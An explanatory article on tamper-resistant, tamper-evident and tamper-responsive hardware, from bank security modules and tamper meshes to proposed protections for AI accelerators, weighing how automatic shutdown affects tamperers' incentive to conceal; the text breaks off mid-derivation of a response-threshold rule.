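# Tamper-responsive shutdown in hardware and the incentive to conceal tampering

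## What tamper response is, and why AI chips raise the question

Tamper response protects devices that hold secrets, such as the sealed computers where banks keep the codes behind their customers' PINs. Tampering means physically opening, probing or altering a device to read its secrets or change what it does. A tamper-responsive device detects this and responds automatically, for example by erasing its secrets, locking itself or destroying part of its circuitry. Banks and armed forces have relied on such devices for decades. More recently, researchers and policy analysts have proposed similar protection for the chips that train and run AI models, so that governments could enforce export rules or international agreements partly through the hardware.

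A device that shuts down when it senses tampering may mainly lead tamperers to avoid detection. Those who trip the sensor lose what they were after, so the shutdown seems to reward working slowly and quietly. It might then stop only clumsy attempts and give the people who depend on the device a false sense of security. But avoiding detection takes time and money, and some tamperers will give up if it takes too much of either. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on who is attacking and what they stand to lose.

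### Vault, alarm and telltale mark

Engineers distinguish protections by what they do to an attack. Weingart's 2000 survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, explains the distinction with comparisons from banking and burglary.

A tamper-resistant device, like a bank vault, makes tampering slow, difficult or expensive. A cash machine's thick steel case resists tampering, and its weight makes it hard to steal, although Weingart noted that thieves had started dragging whole machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. If a device is only tamper-resistant, its owner may not learn of a break-in until somebody notices the damage, and a careful attacker who replaces the parts they removed may leave no visible damage.

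A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and then acts to protect the asset, much like a burglar alarm. Where guards are nearby, sounding an alarm may be enough. If no one is nearby to respond, designers may have the device erase or destroy the secret data instead. Because this approach doesn't depend on thick walls, it also suits small and portable equipment.

A tamper-evident device leaves marks that an inspector can find later. The seal under the cap of a medicine bottle is one example, and Weingart's examples include brittle covers and a white paint that bleeds red when scratched. These marks do not stop an attack or trigger a response to it. They are useful only if someone checks them, so the owner has to audit the device regularly.

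Many systems combine these approaches. Weingart suggested putting a tamper-evident layer on top of a tamper-resistant or tamper-responsive one, because an attack on the inner layer may take days and an audit could find marks on the outer layer before the attacker finishes.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines hardware as tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to tamper with it. It describes hardware as tamper-resistant if tampering is too expensive for some attackers but not all. The same casing could therefore be tamper-proof against a petty thief but only tamper-resistant against a government. These classifications also go out of date as tools get cheaper, which is why Weingart wanted evaluators to repeat their assessments periodically.

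### Why the response became automatic

These protections most often guard a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets its holder decrypt messages or sign them so that others can check their origin. A thief can copy the key and leave the original in place. Because the original still works, its owner sees no reason to replace it.

Long before computers, navies and governments made secret material easy to sink or destroy so that it wouldn't be captured. Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes weighted naval codebooks that the crew could throw overboard if capture was imminent, and lead-lined boxes in which British ministers' aides carried state papers, which would also sink. Some codes were in water-soluble ink. Russian one-time pads, sheets of key material for a single use, were on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. One American wartime cipher machine came with incendiary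 charges.

Most of these measures needed a person who had some warning and was free to act. Surprise attacks gave no warning, and the enemy often captured key material intact. Engineers therefore tried to build the response into the machine. Opening the case of some mechanical cipher machines erased the key settings, and early electronic devices did the same.

An automatic response of this kind protects against an attacker who breaks in, but less against someone with authorized access. The Walker family, a spy ring built around a US Navy communications specialist, sold Navy key material to the Soviet Union for around two decades. They had to keep the theft secret because the Navy would have replaced any key it knew to be stolen. According to Anderson, engineers paid more attention to protecting keys in transit after the case came to light, aiming to reduce "the street value of key material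 to zero." They could do this with a device that made extracting the key difficult, or with one that made extraction obvious.

Banks also worried that ordinary operating systems couldn't keep PINs safe from bank staff. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black box to manage PINs, and banks moved the job onto separate hardware. The result was the hardware security module (HSM), a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. In early models the power supply to the key memory ran through switches under the lid, so opening the lid destroyed the keys. Engineers call this zeroization, which means erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. Maintenance crews set it off whenever they changed the batteries, and the bank's custodians then loaded the keys again. Later modules such as the IBM 4758 detect much subtler intrusions, but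 they still keep the keys from a thief by erasing them, and an honest owner can still restore them from a backup.

### When the owner is the suspect

That bargain assumes an owner who wants the protection to work. With AI chips this may not hold.

AI accelerators are chips, such as data-center GPUs, built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A leading developer may use more than 100,000 of them, yet O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply chain. Policy researchers therefore see accelerators as a practical place to apply rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, outlines a security module for every high-performance data-center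 chip. The module would block the chip from running unless the chip's software was valid and its operating license, where one applied, was up to date.

Such schemes rely heavily on attestation, a device's signed statement about its own state. The chip holds a private key that should never leave it. It measures something about itself, such as which software it has loaded, and signs the measurement with that key. An outside verifier with the matching public key can then confirm that the statement came from that chip and was not altered in transit. Google already uses on-chip features to verify remotely that chips in its data centers are uncompromised. But if someone copied the private key, the signature would prove very little because another machine could produce it, so the old concern about stolen keys applies to AI governance too.

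Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that in the proposals for AI chips, "the users themselves could be attackers." CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. Such an owner possesses the chip lawfully, can work on it in private for years, and may be able to pay for a well-equipped laboratory. A buyer of thousands of identical chips can also sacrifice a few of them.

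Companies had to protect devices from the people who possess them before AI chips raised the problem. Pay-TV companies fought pirates who cloned subscriber cards, and printer makers have tried to keep rival cartridges out of machines that their customers own. AI chips differ mostly in the stakes and the budgets involved. Secretly evading the rules on them could bring a company or a state a considerable economic or military advantage, and CNAS notes that commercial versions of the relevant technology do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Bellemare makes a similar point in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) about trusted execution environments, the walled-off areas of a processor that keep code and data private from the rest of the machine. Their security depends on trusting that whoever has physical access will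 not attack them.

An owner might tamper with a chip to hide where it is. US export controls restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching unauthorized countries, though nobody knows how many. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

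Smuggling is not evidence of tampering, however, because a smuggler has no need to tamper with chips that report nothing. A motive to tamper appears once chips must confirm their location, for example by signing replies to servers at known places, which estimate the distance from the delay in each reply. An owner who could read the signing key might have a different device answer from the approved site. A 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would require licensed exporters to report credible information about tampering, including efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify" location checks. A House committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and by November negotiations were under way on including it in the annual defense bill, according to Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

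A second goal is to escape limits on use. Under the offline licensing that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a license unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops or slows down until its operator obtains another. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, each checking separately for current authorization. Other schemes would have the chip provide evidence of how it is used. One is flexHEG, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes as an on-device processor that makes verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behavior. An owner might tamper to run the chip without a license, or to report less computation than the chip had done.

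Another concern is the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. The attacker could be a data-center operator running another company's model, or an intruder with access to the building.

Whether a shutdown works depends on which of these goals the tamperer has. Someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once, so disabling the chip afterward is too late. The response has to erase the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, before anyone can read them out. Someone running a chip without a license needs it to keep working for months or years, so disabling it defeats their purpose. The same is true of someone hiding a chip's location, since a smuggled accelerator that no longer computes is worth little to its buyer.

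### Who minds being caught

Aarne, Fist and Withers sort the settings in which AI chips might operate by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being discovered, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are "very averse to being discovered." One example might be a cloud company in a friendly country, which could lose its supply of chips and face prosecution. In a covertly adversarial context, attackers will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught, as a government might when secretly breaking an agreement it had signed. In an openly adversarial context, attackers will spend very significant resources and do not care whether they are discovered, perhaps because they are already under sanctions and have little left to lose.

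Concealment therefore matters to attackers in the first two contexts but apparently not in the third. A covert adversary is willing to tamper but wants to avoid being found out, while an overt adversary does not mind being found out as long as the tampering works. The distinction affects which protection is worth having. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. This relies on the owner fearing detection, which an overt adversary does not, and an overt adversary may also refuse to let the inspector in.

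But "discovery" can mean that a regulator learns of the tampering or that the chip's own sensor detects it. An overt adversary can ignore the regulator, but still has a reason to hide from a sensor that will wipe a key or ruin a chip the plan depends on. A covert adversary is already hiding from people, and automatic shutdown adds the risk of losing the use of the chip. How far either adversary can act on the incentive to hide depends on how hard the sensor is to avoid.

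## How a sealed device detects intrusion

IBM began developing a line of security modules in the 1980s, and over the following decade its designers fixed one weakness after another to make the sensors harder to avoid. The best-known module, the IBM 4758, is also one of the few high-security devices that outsiders have attacked for years and then written about.

### What each design had to fix

The lid switches in early modules did not detect an attacker who cut through the casing elsewhere, so makers added photocells to detect light inside the case and tilt switches to detect movement. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a maintenance engineer with a legitimate reason to open the case could still disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

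By about 2000 the better products separated the parts that need servicing, such as batteries, from a core containing the processor, key memory and alarm circuits. Makers set the core in a solid block of epoxy, a process called potting. An attacker would have to cut or drill through the epoxy to reach the keys, and the guard escorting the service engineer was supposed to notice. Anderson doubts that a guard on minimum wage can tell whether a specialist is repairing an exotic machine or stealing its keys. He also says that scraping away the epoxy without wrecking the circuits is "just a matter of patience" for a competent attacker left alone for a short time.

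IBM researchers were working on intrusion detection in the 1980s, in a project called Abyss that aimed to prevent software piracy (Dyer, Lindemann et al., 2001, *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*). In one early version, they wound fine wire loosely around the device, connected it to a sensing circuit and set everything in epoxy. Cutting into the epoxy would break the wire, and the circuit would erase the keys. But an attacker who wore the epoxy away slowly enough could uncover the wire intact and bypass it electrically. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip in a commercial security token, which showed that a good laboratory can attack a live circuit protected in this way.

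The IBM 4753, launched in 1991, used a membrane printed with conductive ink instead of the wire. The material around the membrane was tougher than the ink but chemically similar, so an attacker would struggle to remove it without also removing the ink.

The 4758, which reached the market in August 1997, had a membrane with four overlapping zigzag conductors. These were made from almost the same material as the sheet holding them and the potting covering them, so an attacker cutting inward would have trouble finding them. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, compare the assembly to gift wrapping. The flexible sheets fold around the module, and a thin cable comes out between the folds so that no opening is needed for a connector. The sensing circuit checks for damage to each layer and for accidental contact between layers. An attacker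 therefore has to get through every layer undetected, which is unlikely even for one, while the layers already passed may still be active.

Attackers can also try to stop the erasure from working. Memory chips can hold their contents for a while without power if they are cold enough, and radiation can fix the contents in place. The 4758 therefore has temperature and radiation sensors that trigger the response before either can happen. It also monitors its supply voltage, because a processor running outside its normal limits may make errors that reveal secrets. Memory can also retain data that it has stored for a long time. In one module that had held the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits came back at power-up after the keys should have been gone. The 4758's software periodically inverts its stored data to prevent this.

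Metal shielding blocks the faint radio emissions that can reveal what a processor is doing. Smith and Weingart describe a grounded shield around the finished package, while *Tamper Resistance* places aluminum shielding inside the membrane, where an attacker would have to get through the sensor before cutting a slot in it.

### What a mesh measures

The membranes in these modules are tamper meshes, layers of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or disturbs them. A circuit usually monitors their resistance by passing a small current through the conductors and comparing the reading with an expected value. A cut stops the current, and an accidental connection between two conductors shortens the current's path and lowers the resistance.

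Weingart preferred conductors with high resistance along their whole length, because partial damage then changes the reading too. He also recommended folding the conductor back on itself, so that adjacent strands are far apart along the circuit. If a tool bridges them, the current skips a long stretch of conductor and the reading changes a lot. An ordinary printed circuit board can serve as a cheaper mesh, but its copper lines run in regular rows and are easy to find and connect to.

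The spacing of the conductors limits how small a hole the mesh can detect. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examines two commercial modules. On the most sensitive layer of the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, the conductors are at most 0.3 mm apart, and their layout varies from one device to the next. The other module, from HP, has a single loop of tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart.

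The designer also has to decide how large a change counts as tampering. Resistance drifts with temperature and age, so the circuit needs some tolerance. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who disables a 5 mm by 5 mm patch of a 100 mm by 100 mm mesh. The patch is 1/400 of the area, so the total resistance changes by roughly 0.25%. To detect that, the circuit must measure to about one part in 500, and the mesh must drift by less than that as it warms and cools. A tighter tolerance catches smaller intrusions but also triggers the response more often when nobody has touched the device. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes the same "dilemma" for meshes monitored by capacitance.

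Capacitance is the amount of charge that two separated conductors can hold at a given voltage. It depends on their shape, the gap between them and whatever fills the gap, so a hole or a nearby object can change it. A mesh with many electrodes gives a separate reading wherever two of them cross. These readings provide far more information than the resistance of one long loop and can show roughly where the damage is.

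### Why the sensor needs a battery

If a mesh stopped working whenever someone unplugged the device, an attacker could unplug it, open it and work on it for as long as they liked. Locking the device in a safe wouldn't help much. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture by David Boak of the US National Security Agency, who estimated that the best safes hold out against an expert for only several minutes.

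The 4758's detection circuit runs all the time. When the module has no outside power, the circuit runs on the same small battery that preserves the secret memory. If that battery also fails, the keys disappear. This may inconvenience an honest owner, but keeping the keys would be worse, because someone could have altered the detection circuit while it was off.

Immler and colleagues list the drawbacks of using a battery. It adds weight and bulk, narrows the device's temperature range and rules out long storage. The manufacturer has to arm the sensor at the factory, so it is active during shipping, when heat, cold and vibration may be worse than in service. Suppliers typically send such modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. The IBM 4765's specified operating range is only 10 to 35 °C, and the HP module needed ten batteries. Smith and Weingart acknowledge that cold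 storage or an improper battery change could trigger the 4758's tamper response.

Because the battery has to last for years, the sensing circuit can draw very little current, which makes precise measurement harder. Some researchers have looked for materials that need no power. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) proposes building shape-memory materials into chip packages, where tampering would permanently change their shape. This change would record the intrusion, but it wouldn't protect a key that the intruder had already read.

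### Covers that generate the key

Immler and colleagues tried to eliminate the battery by not storing a key. Their design relies on a physically unclonable function (PUF), an object whose random manufacturing variations serve as a fingerprint. Here, the PUF is a flexible circuit board that covers the device and contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Small irregularities in the electrode tracks give each cover its own pattern of capacitances, which even the manufacturer can't deliberately reproduce.

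When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks the mesh for broken or shorted conductors. It then sends signals through one set of electrodes, measures what reaches the other set, and compares neighboring electrodes to obtain 128 small differences in capacitance. It sorts each difference into one of about 40 ranges, corrects a limited number of errors using data saved at the factory, and combines the results into a key that decrypts the device's secrets. The key does not exist while the power is off, so the device needs no battery to protect it. If someone drilled through the cover during that time, the measurements no longer produce the correct key and the secrets stay encrypted.

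The team measured 115 covers to check that they differed from one another and gave stable readings, then drilled into several. They estimated that a single 0.3 mm hole, left unrepaired, shifts at least 23 of the 128 values and destroys about 80 bits of the key. Each missing bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so losing 80 bits makes a search infeasible.

Repairing the damage weakened this protection considerably. In one test, the team made a 5 mm hole and reconnected the electrodes, though some of the work was easier than it would be for a real attacker. Eighteen values were still wrong, leaving about 62 missing bits, which the team no longer considered infeasible to search. After they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values were wrong. By the same arithmetic, that leaves about 28 missing bits, and a computer can easily make the few hundred million guesses needed to find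 them. The attacker would still have to obtain the other measurements, and the team didn't know how anyone could do so through such a small hole.

A separate check on the total capacitance, rather than the differences, detected both repaired covers, so against a careful attacker the design again depends on a sensor, a threshold and an alarm circuit. The evidence on everyday reliability is also limited. The team found manageable drift from −20 to +60 °C, but they tested only one circuit board and three unpotted covers.

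Removing the battery also gives the attacker time. A battery-powered mesh can respond at the first cut, but damage to an unpowered PUF cover has no effect until the device next starts, so someone can work on it for weeks. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that they must consider attacks that an always-on sensor would rule out. The extra time could be very useful to a tamperer who wants to repair the damage and go unnoticed.

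Even so, O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring PUF enclosures for AI hardware to avoid batteries. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cautions that deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so a running device would probably need active sensors as well. It also notes that losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator can't operate without the data the key decrypts.

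### Radio sensing inside the case

A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is awkward for something as large as a server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case instead. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off everything in the case before they reach the other, so the received signal depends on the whole interior. Adding an object or opening the lid changes the signal.

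Their main instrument measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies and compared each reading with a reference from a time when the device was known to be intact. If the current strength at one frequency is *a* and the reference strength is *b*, the deviation is

d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The deviation at each frequency is 0 when the two signal strengths are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. If the signal has doubled in strength, the deviation is 0.2. The system averages the deviations across all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

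Fans and heat also change the signal. The team therefore took 300 readings while varying the load on the server's processors, and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over ten days, a robot then repeatedly inserted a needle 1 mm thick to a depth of 40 mm at 117 positions in the lid of a running server. With the threshold set so that no normal reading caused an alarm, the laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

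These are good results for a prototype, but the conditions were favorable. The 117 positions were all in the part of the case that the radio covered well, and the needle could also reach positions outside that area. The team used only metal needles and drilled the holes beforehand. Detection was weaker near the walls, and the radio equipment sat outside the case it was supposed to protect. The design still needs a battery, because it has to treat any loss of power as an intrusion.

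The original system used 7 GHz of radio bandwidth, which may conflict with spectrum rules, and its security relied on attackers being unable to predict how their tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by adding a panel of 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes how radio waves travel through the case.

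The team also tested a thinner needle, 0.3 mm across, at 250 positions. With the full bandwidth, the system detected every insertion. With the narrow 20 MHz band they wanted to use, performance depended heavily on the computer's fan. With the reflectors set at random and the fan off, the system missed about 24% of insertions and gave no false alarms. With the fan on, 83% of normal readings triggered an alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of insertions. Adjusting the reflectors to cancel out the fan's effect reduced misses to 23%, with no false alarms.

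The panel solved the fan problem, but the narrowband system still missed more than a fifth of insertions. Whether that would deter an attacker depends partly on how many insertions the attack needs. If each had an independent 23% chance of going undetected, all three insertions in a three-insertion attack would go undetected about 1% of the time. But the misses cluster at particular positions, so an attacker who knew those positions would succeed much more often.

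The panel also makes the sensor harder to fool. An attacker with an exact copy of the computer might work out how an intrusion changes the signal and transmit another signal to hide the change. Changing the reflector settings and keeping them secret makes that calculation unreliable. In simulations based on the team's measurements, the attacker escaped detection less than 10% of the time at the frequencies where the reflectors had the most effect. Security then depends on keeping the settings secret rather than on the computer being hard to copy.

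### Meshes that rotate

Fine meshes are expensive to make, so Götte and Scheuermann proposed spinning a coarse, cheap one around a stationary computer. An attacker would have to stop the mesh or work on it while it moved, and an accelerometer on the rotating part would detect any attempt to slow it.

Anything moving in a circle accelerates toward the center at ω²r, where ω is the speed of rotation and r is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a sensor on the rotating mesh 10 cm from the axis measures more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity. Because the speed is squared, halving it cuts the reading to a quarter, a change any commercial sensor can detect. Ordinary vibration produces much smaller accelerations. Even a car's structure experiences more than 10 times gravity only in a crash at about 30 km/h or faster.

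People can tolerate only about 20 times gravity, and only for seconds, so an attacker could not rotate along with the mesh and would need a remotely controlled machine that turned in step with it. Rotation does not make the coarse mesh better at detecting a small hole, but an attacker needs much more equipment and preparation to make one. The shaft remains a weak point because the mesh moves slowly near the axis. The prototype left the shaft unprotected to keep construction simple.

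Air can flow through gaps in a spinning mesh, whereas a potted module has to conduct its heat out through layers of resin. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a sealed enclosure limits a processor to around 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 for a conventional cooler. However, the spinning mesh needs a battery-powered motor, which they assume draws 10 watts. A large laptop battery would therefore last about ten hours, and a two-day courier delivery would take the equivalent of five to ten of them.

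The designers built a prototype from ordinary circuit boards and an accelerometer made for cars, and concluded that even this provides a useful level of security. The figures for power, cooling and human tolerance are design calculations, so they are little evidence of how well the device would resist a determined attacker.

### What public testing has found

When IBM launched the 4753, it sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations. It later designed the 4758 to resist the last group. Anderson and his students put considerable effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, but *Tamper Resistance* reports that they never found a way through its hardware. This is fairly strong evidence that the hardware resists attack, since the team was skilled and IBM had published much of the design. But it is one team's experience with one product, and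 a government could spend far more on an attack.

In 2021 Staat and colleagues knew of no public case of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. The lack of public cases is only limited evidence that these modules are secure. Staat and colleagues note that manufacturers still tend to keep their designs secret, and that companies do most of the testing. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had worked on physical security for more than 25 years and that the results remained classified. An intelligence agency that had broken a module would have a strong reason to keep this secret, because the owners would replace the module if they found out.

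Cheaper devices have a worse public security record. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bypassed the tamper detection in two payment terminal models and could extract card details and PINs. Terminals and bank modules use some of the same sensing methods, so a buyer who knows only that a device has a mesh knows little about how good its protection is.

The banking software that most 4758 users ran had serious flaws. Mike Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the host computer could send the module a series of permitted commands that made it reveal PINs or keys. Most of these flaws came from having to work with older equipment, and most other modules were worse. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in another company's module that let them install their own firmware and download all the module's secrets. These attacks went through the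 modules' ordinary connections, so the tamper sensors had nothing to detect.

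## What a device does when it detects tampering, and what a mistaken response costs

The designer of a sealed module has to decide what the device should do when a sensor reading looks wrong. The options range from logging the event to destroying the chip. Harsher responses take more away from a tamperer, but also from an honest owner when there is a false alarm.

| Response | What it protects | Can anyone undo it? |
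|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Nothing directly, but investigators get a record | There is nothing to undo |
| Alert someone | Whatever that person can still save | Yes, after checking the device |
| Lock until an authorized reset | Use of the device, and its secrets while the lock holds | Yes, whoever has the authority to reset it |
| Zeroize | The erased secrets | The device may work again, but the secrets return only from a backup |
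| Disable permanently | Against further use, and any secrets the device also erases | No, the owner needs a new device |
| Destroy | Against further use, and secrets that erasure might miss | No |

### From a log entry to a destroyed chip

A log helps only if someone reads it and the tamperer can't alter it. *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* (Smith, Arnold and Kisley, 2021) describes the log in IBM's 4769, a successor to the 4758. The log covers events such as key changes and firmware updates. The module signs each record when someone reads it out, so a forged or edited record would fail the signature check. The customer still has to check the records for anything suspicious.

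An alert may give someone time to act. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a module with tamper switches that alert the operator if someone interferes with its removable lid. This works well for a bank whose operator wants to keep intruders out. If the operator is the suspect, the alert has to go to someone else, and the operator may be able to cut the connection.

A device that locks itself doesn't rely on anyone acting quickly. Thales' *Security in Operation*, a manual section for a family of HSMs, explains that by default an intrusion into the case halts the module. The stored keys survive, but only the security officer, the module's senior administrator, can then log in and clear the lock. A customer can instead set the module to delete its key stores and user roles, which staff would then have to set up again and restore from a backup. A customer can also turn off both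 protections and receive only a warning, but Thales advises against this.

The response also depends on what the sensor detects. A slightly high temperature triggers a warning that clears itself, while a larger change halts the module. Removing the battery or letting it run flat always wipes the module, whatever the customer has chosen. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* adds that after tampering with the case, the owner can regain access by rebooting. After three failed logins by the security officer, the contents can be restored only from a backup, so an honest owner can lose more by forgetting a password than by opening the case.

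Locking a device leaves its secrets inside. In *Tamper Protection*, an older page, Thales concedes that a thief with unlimited resources and a good laboratory might get through the module's physical defenses. The thief would still need the owner's passwords or physical login keys to make sense of the data. Zeroization avoids much of this risk by leaving the thief far less to find.

IBM's 4769 goes further, erasing its secrets within 100 nanoseconds if its sensors detect a disturbed mesh, an extreme temperature or voltage, or the loss of both external and battery power. According to Smith and colleagues, it is then permanently disabled except for some diagnostic functions. IBM warns in its installation manual that this happens whether the trigger was "tampering or accident." An owner with backups can load the keys into another module, but has to buy that module.

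For AI chips, O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the chip needs to start up. They also suggest permanent changes, such as blowing fuses inside the chip or deleting the calibration data for its connections to other hardware.

Researchers have also studied destroying the chip itself, which could protect secrets that erasure might miss. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, called the approach effective, but three of the eight reported tests failed or had unclear results.

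### What erasing a key leaves behind

Zeroization protects secrets, but it doesn't necessarily stop anyone from using the chip afterward. *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020), by the cryptographic testing company atsec, notes that at the highest level of FIPS 140-3, a US security standard, erasing all of a module's secrets must return it to its factory state. A module in that state can go back into service with new keys, but the 4769 can't because it also loses the device key it needs to operate.

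Which keys an AI chip should erase depends on who is tampering with it. Erasing the key to a model's weights could stop a thief, but an unlicensed owner can keep using the chip unless it needs the erased key to compute and the owner can't bypass the part that checks for it.

The erased key might also be the one the chip used to sign statements about itself. Without it, the chip could no longer prove that it was genuine or where it was. An outside verifier would notice the missing signatures, but the chip might still work, and an owner who didn't mind being detected could keep using it.

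Erasure can also be incomplete. The 4758's designers had to guard against traces of data remaining in memory, which engineers call memory remanence. Ordinary computers have the same weakness because their memory keeps its contents for several seconds without power. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues used this to recover encryption keys after a restart.

Data in storage designed to keep it without power can survive erasure. *Tamper Resistance* reports that in 2005 Skorobogatov recovered data from the flash memory of small processors even after several erasures. Many flash devices also move data to spread wear across the chip, so an instruction to erase a key may remove the current copy and leave an older one elsewhere.

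Testing helps, but remanence varies unpredictably between memory chips, even within a product line. Anderson warns that a device might pass a test with one batch of chips and fail a year later with another batch of the same make. Memory manufacturers have little reason to keep remanence constant, since most customers don't care about it.

Designers can make erasure easier by keeping very little data in readable form. If a module encrypts everything else, it only has to erase one short key to make that data useless. This is particularly helpful for model weights, which are far too large to overwrite instantly. But an accelerator has to decrypt weights to use them, so the response must also clear any readable copies in its working memory.

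### What FIPS 140-3 requires

*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), better known as FIPS 140-3, is a standard from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Federal agencies use it when they buy cryptographic modules to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Accredited laboratories test products against its four levels, which are intended for settings that range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. Most of the detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012).

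AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarizes the physical requirements. Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality components, and Level 2 adds tamper evidence. A Level 3 module needs a strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings. It must also detect tampering at any removable cover or door and respond by immediately erasing every secret it holds unencrypted. At Level 4, detection and response must cover the entire enclosure. An attacker who cuts through a side wall might therefore avoid a Level 3 module's sensors, but a Level 4 module should respond.

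Levels 3 and 4 also cover abnormal conditions such as extreme temperatures and voltages. A manufacturer can meet Level 3 either by building in protection against these conditions or by having a laboratory verify that they don't compromise the module's security. Level 4 requires the built-in protection, as well as defenses against fault induction, in which an attacker deliberately disturbs a module to cause errors they can exploit.

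Level 3 and Level 4 products have historically been far apart. IBM engineers proposed six levels, and the first version of the standard adopted the lowest three and the highest. *Tamper Resistance* reports that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. From the 1990s until 2019, many of the better commercial products aimed for a level in between, which engineers called level 3.5.

The IBM 4769 holds a Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST's *Certificate #4079* now lists the module as historical because NIST retired the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates after September 21, 2026. The change doesn't mean anyone found a flaw in the module.

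For AI chips, the larger limitation is the standard's purpose. NIST aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, with adversaries in mind such as hackers and economic competitors who are after someone else's data. Erasing the data is a sensible response to them. But it may not stop an owner who wants to keep using a chip in breach of a rule, because a module could meet the tamper-response requirements and still be fully usable after a reset. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that standards like Levels 3 and 4 could be extended for AI hardware, although the extensions they name concern performance and information leaks.

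### Setting the threshold

NIST's stated goal concerns the burden on the attacker. A designer also has to consider the burden on the honest owner, because a tighter tolerance catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms.

Anderson says that temperature causes the most trouble. An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, so a module that destroys its secrets when frozen can't be shipped reliably through normal distribution channels. His group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they didn't work when they arrived. Cold during transport may have caused this, although secondhand modules could also have flat batteries. Makers of military equipment have a harder task because their products have to tolerate −55 to 155 °C.

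Smartcard designers faced the same trade-off. Some attackers slowed a card's clock signal to make the chip easier to study, so designers added circuits that reset the card when the clock ran too slowly. But cheap card readers produced erratic clock signals whenever they powered up a card, which caused many false alarms. Cards eventually got their own internal clocks, which was better than changing the threshold because the card no longer relied on a signal that both legitimate card readers and attackers could disturb.

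If a reading remains ambiguous, statisticians have a standard rule for deciding when to respond. Let π be the estimated probability, before checking the sensor, that someone has tampered with the device, and let C_F and C_M be the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the reading points to tampering, and equals the probability of that reading on a tampered device divided by its probability on an untouched one.

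Before the reading, the odds of tampering are π/(1 − π). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the reading. Responding wastes C_F if the device is untouched, and doing nothing loses C_M if someone has tampered with it. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice on average when the new odds are greater than C_F/C_M. Rearranging this gives the rule:

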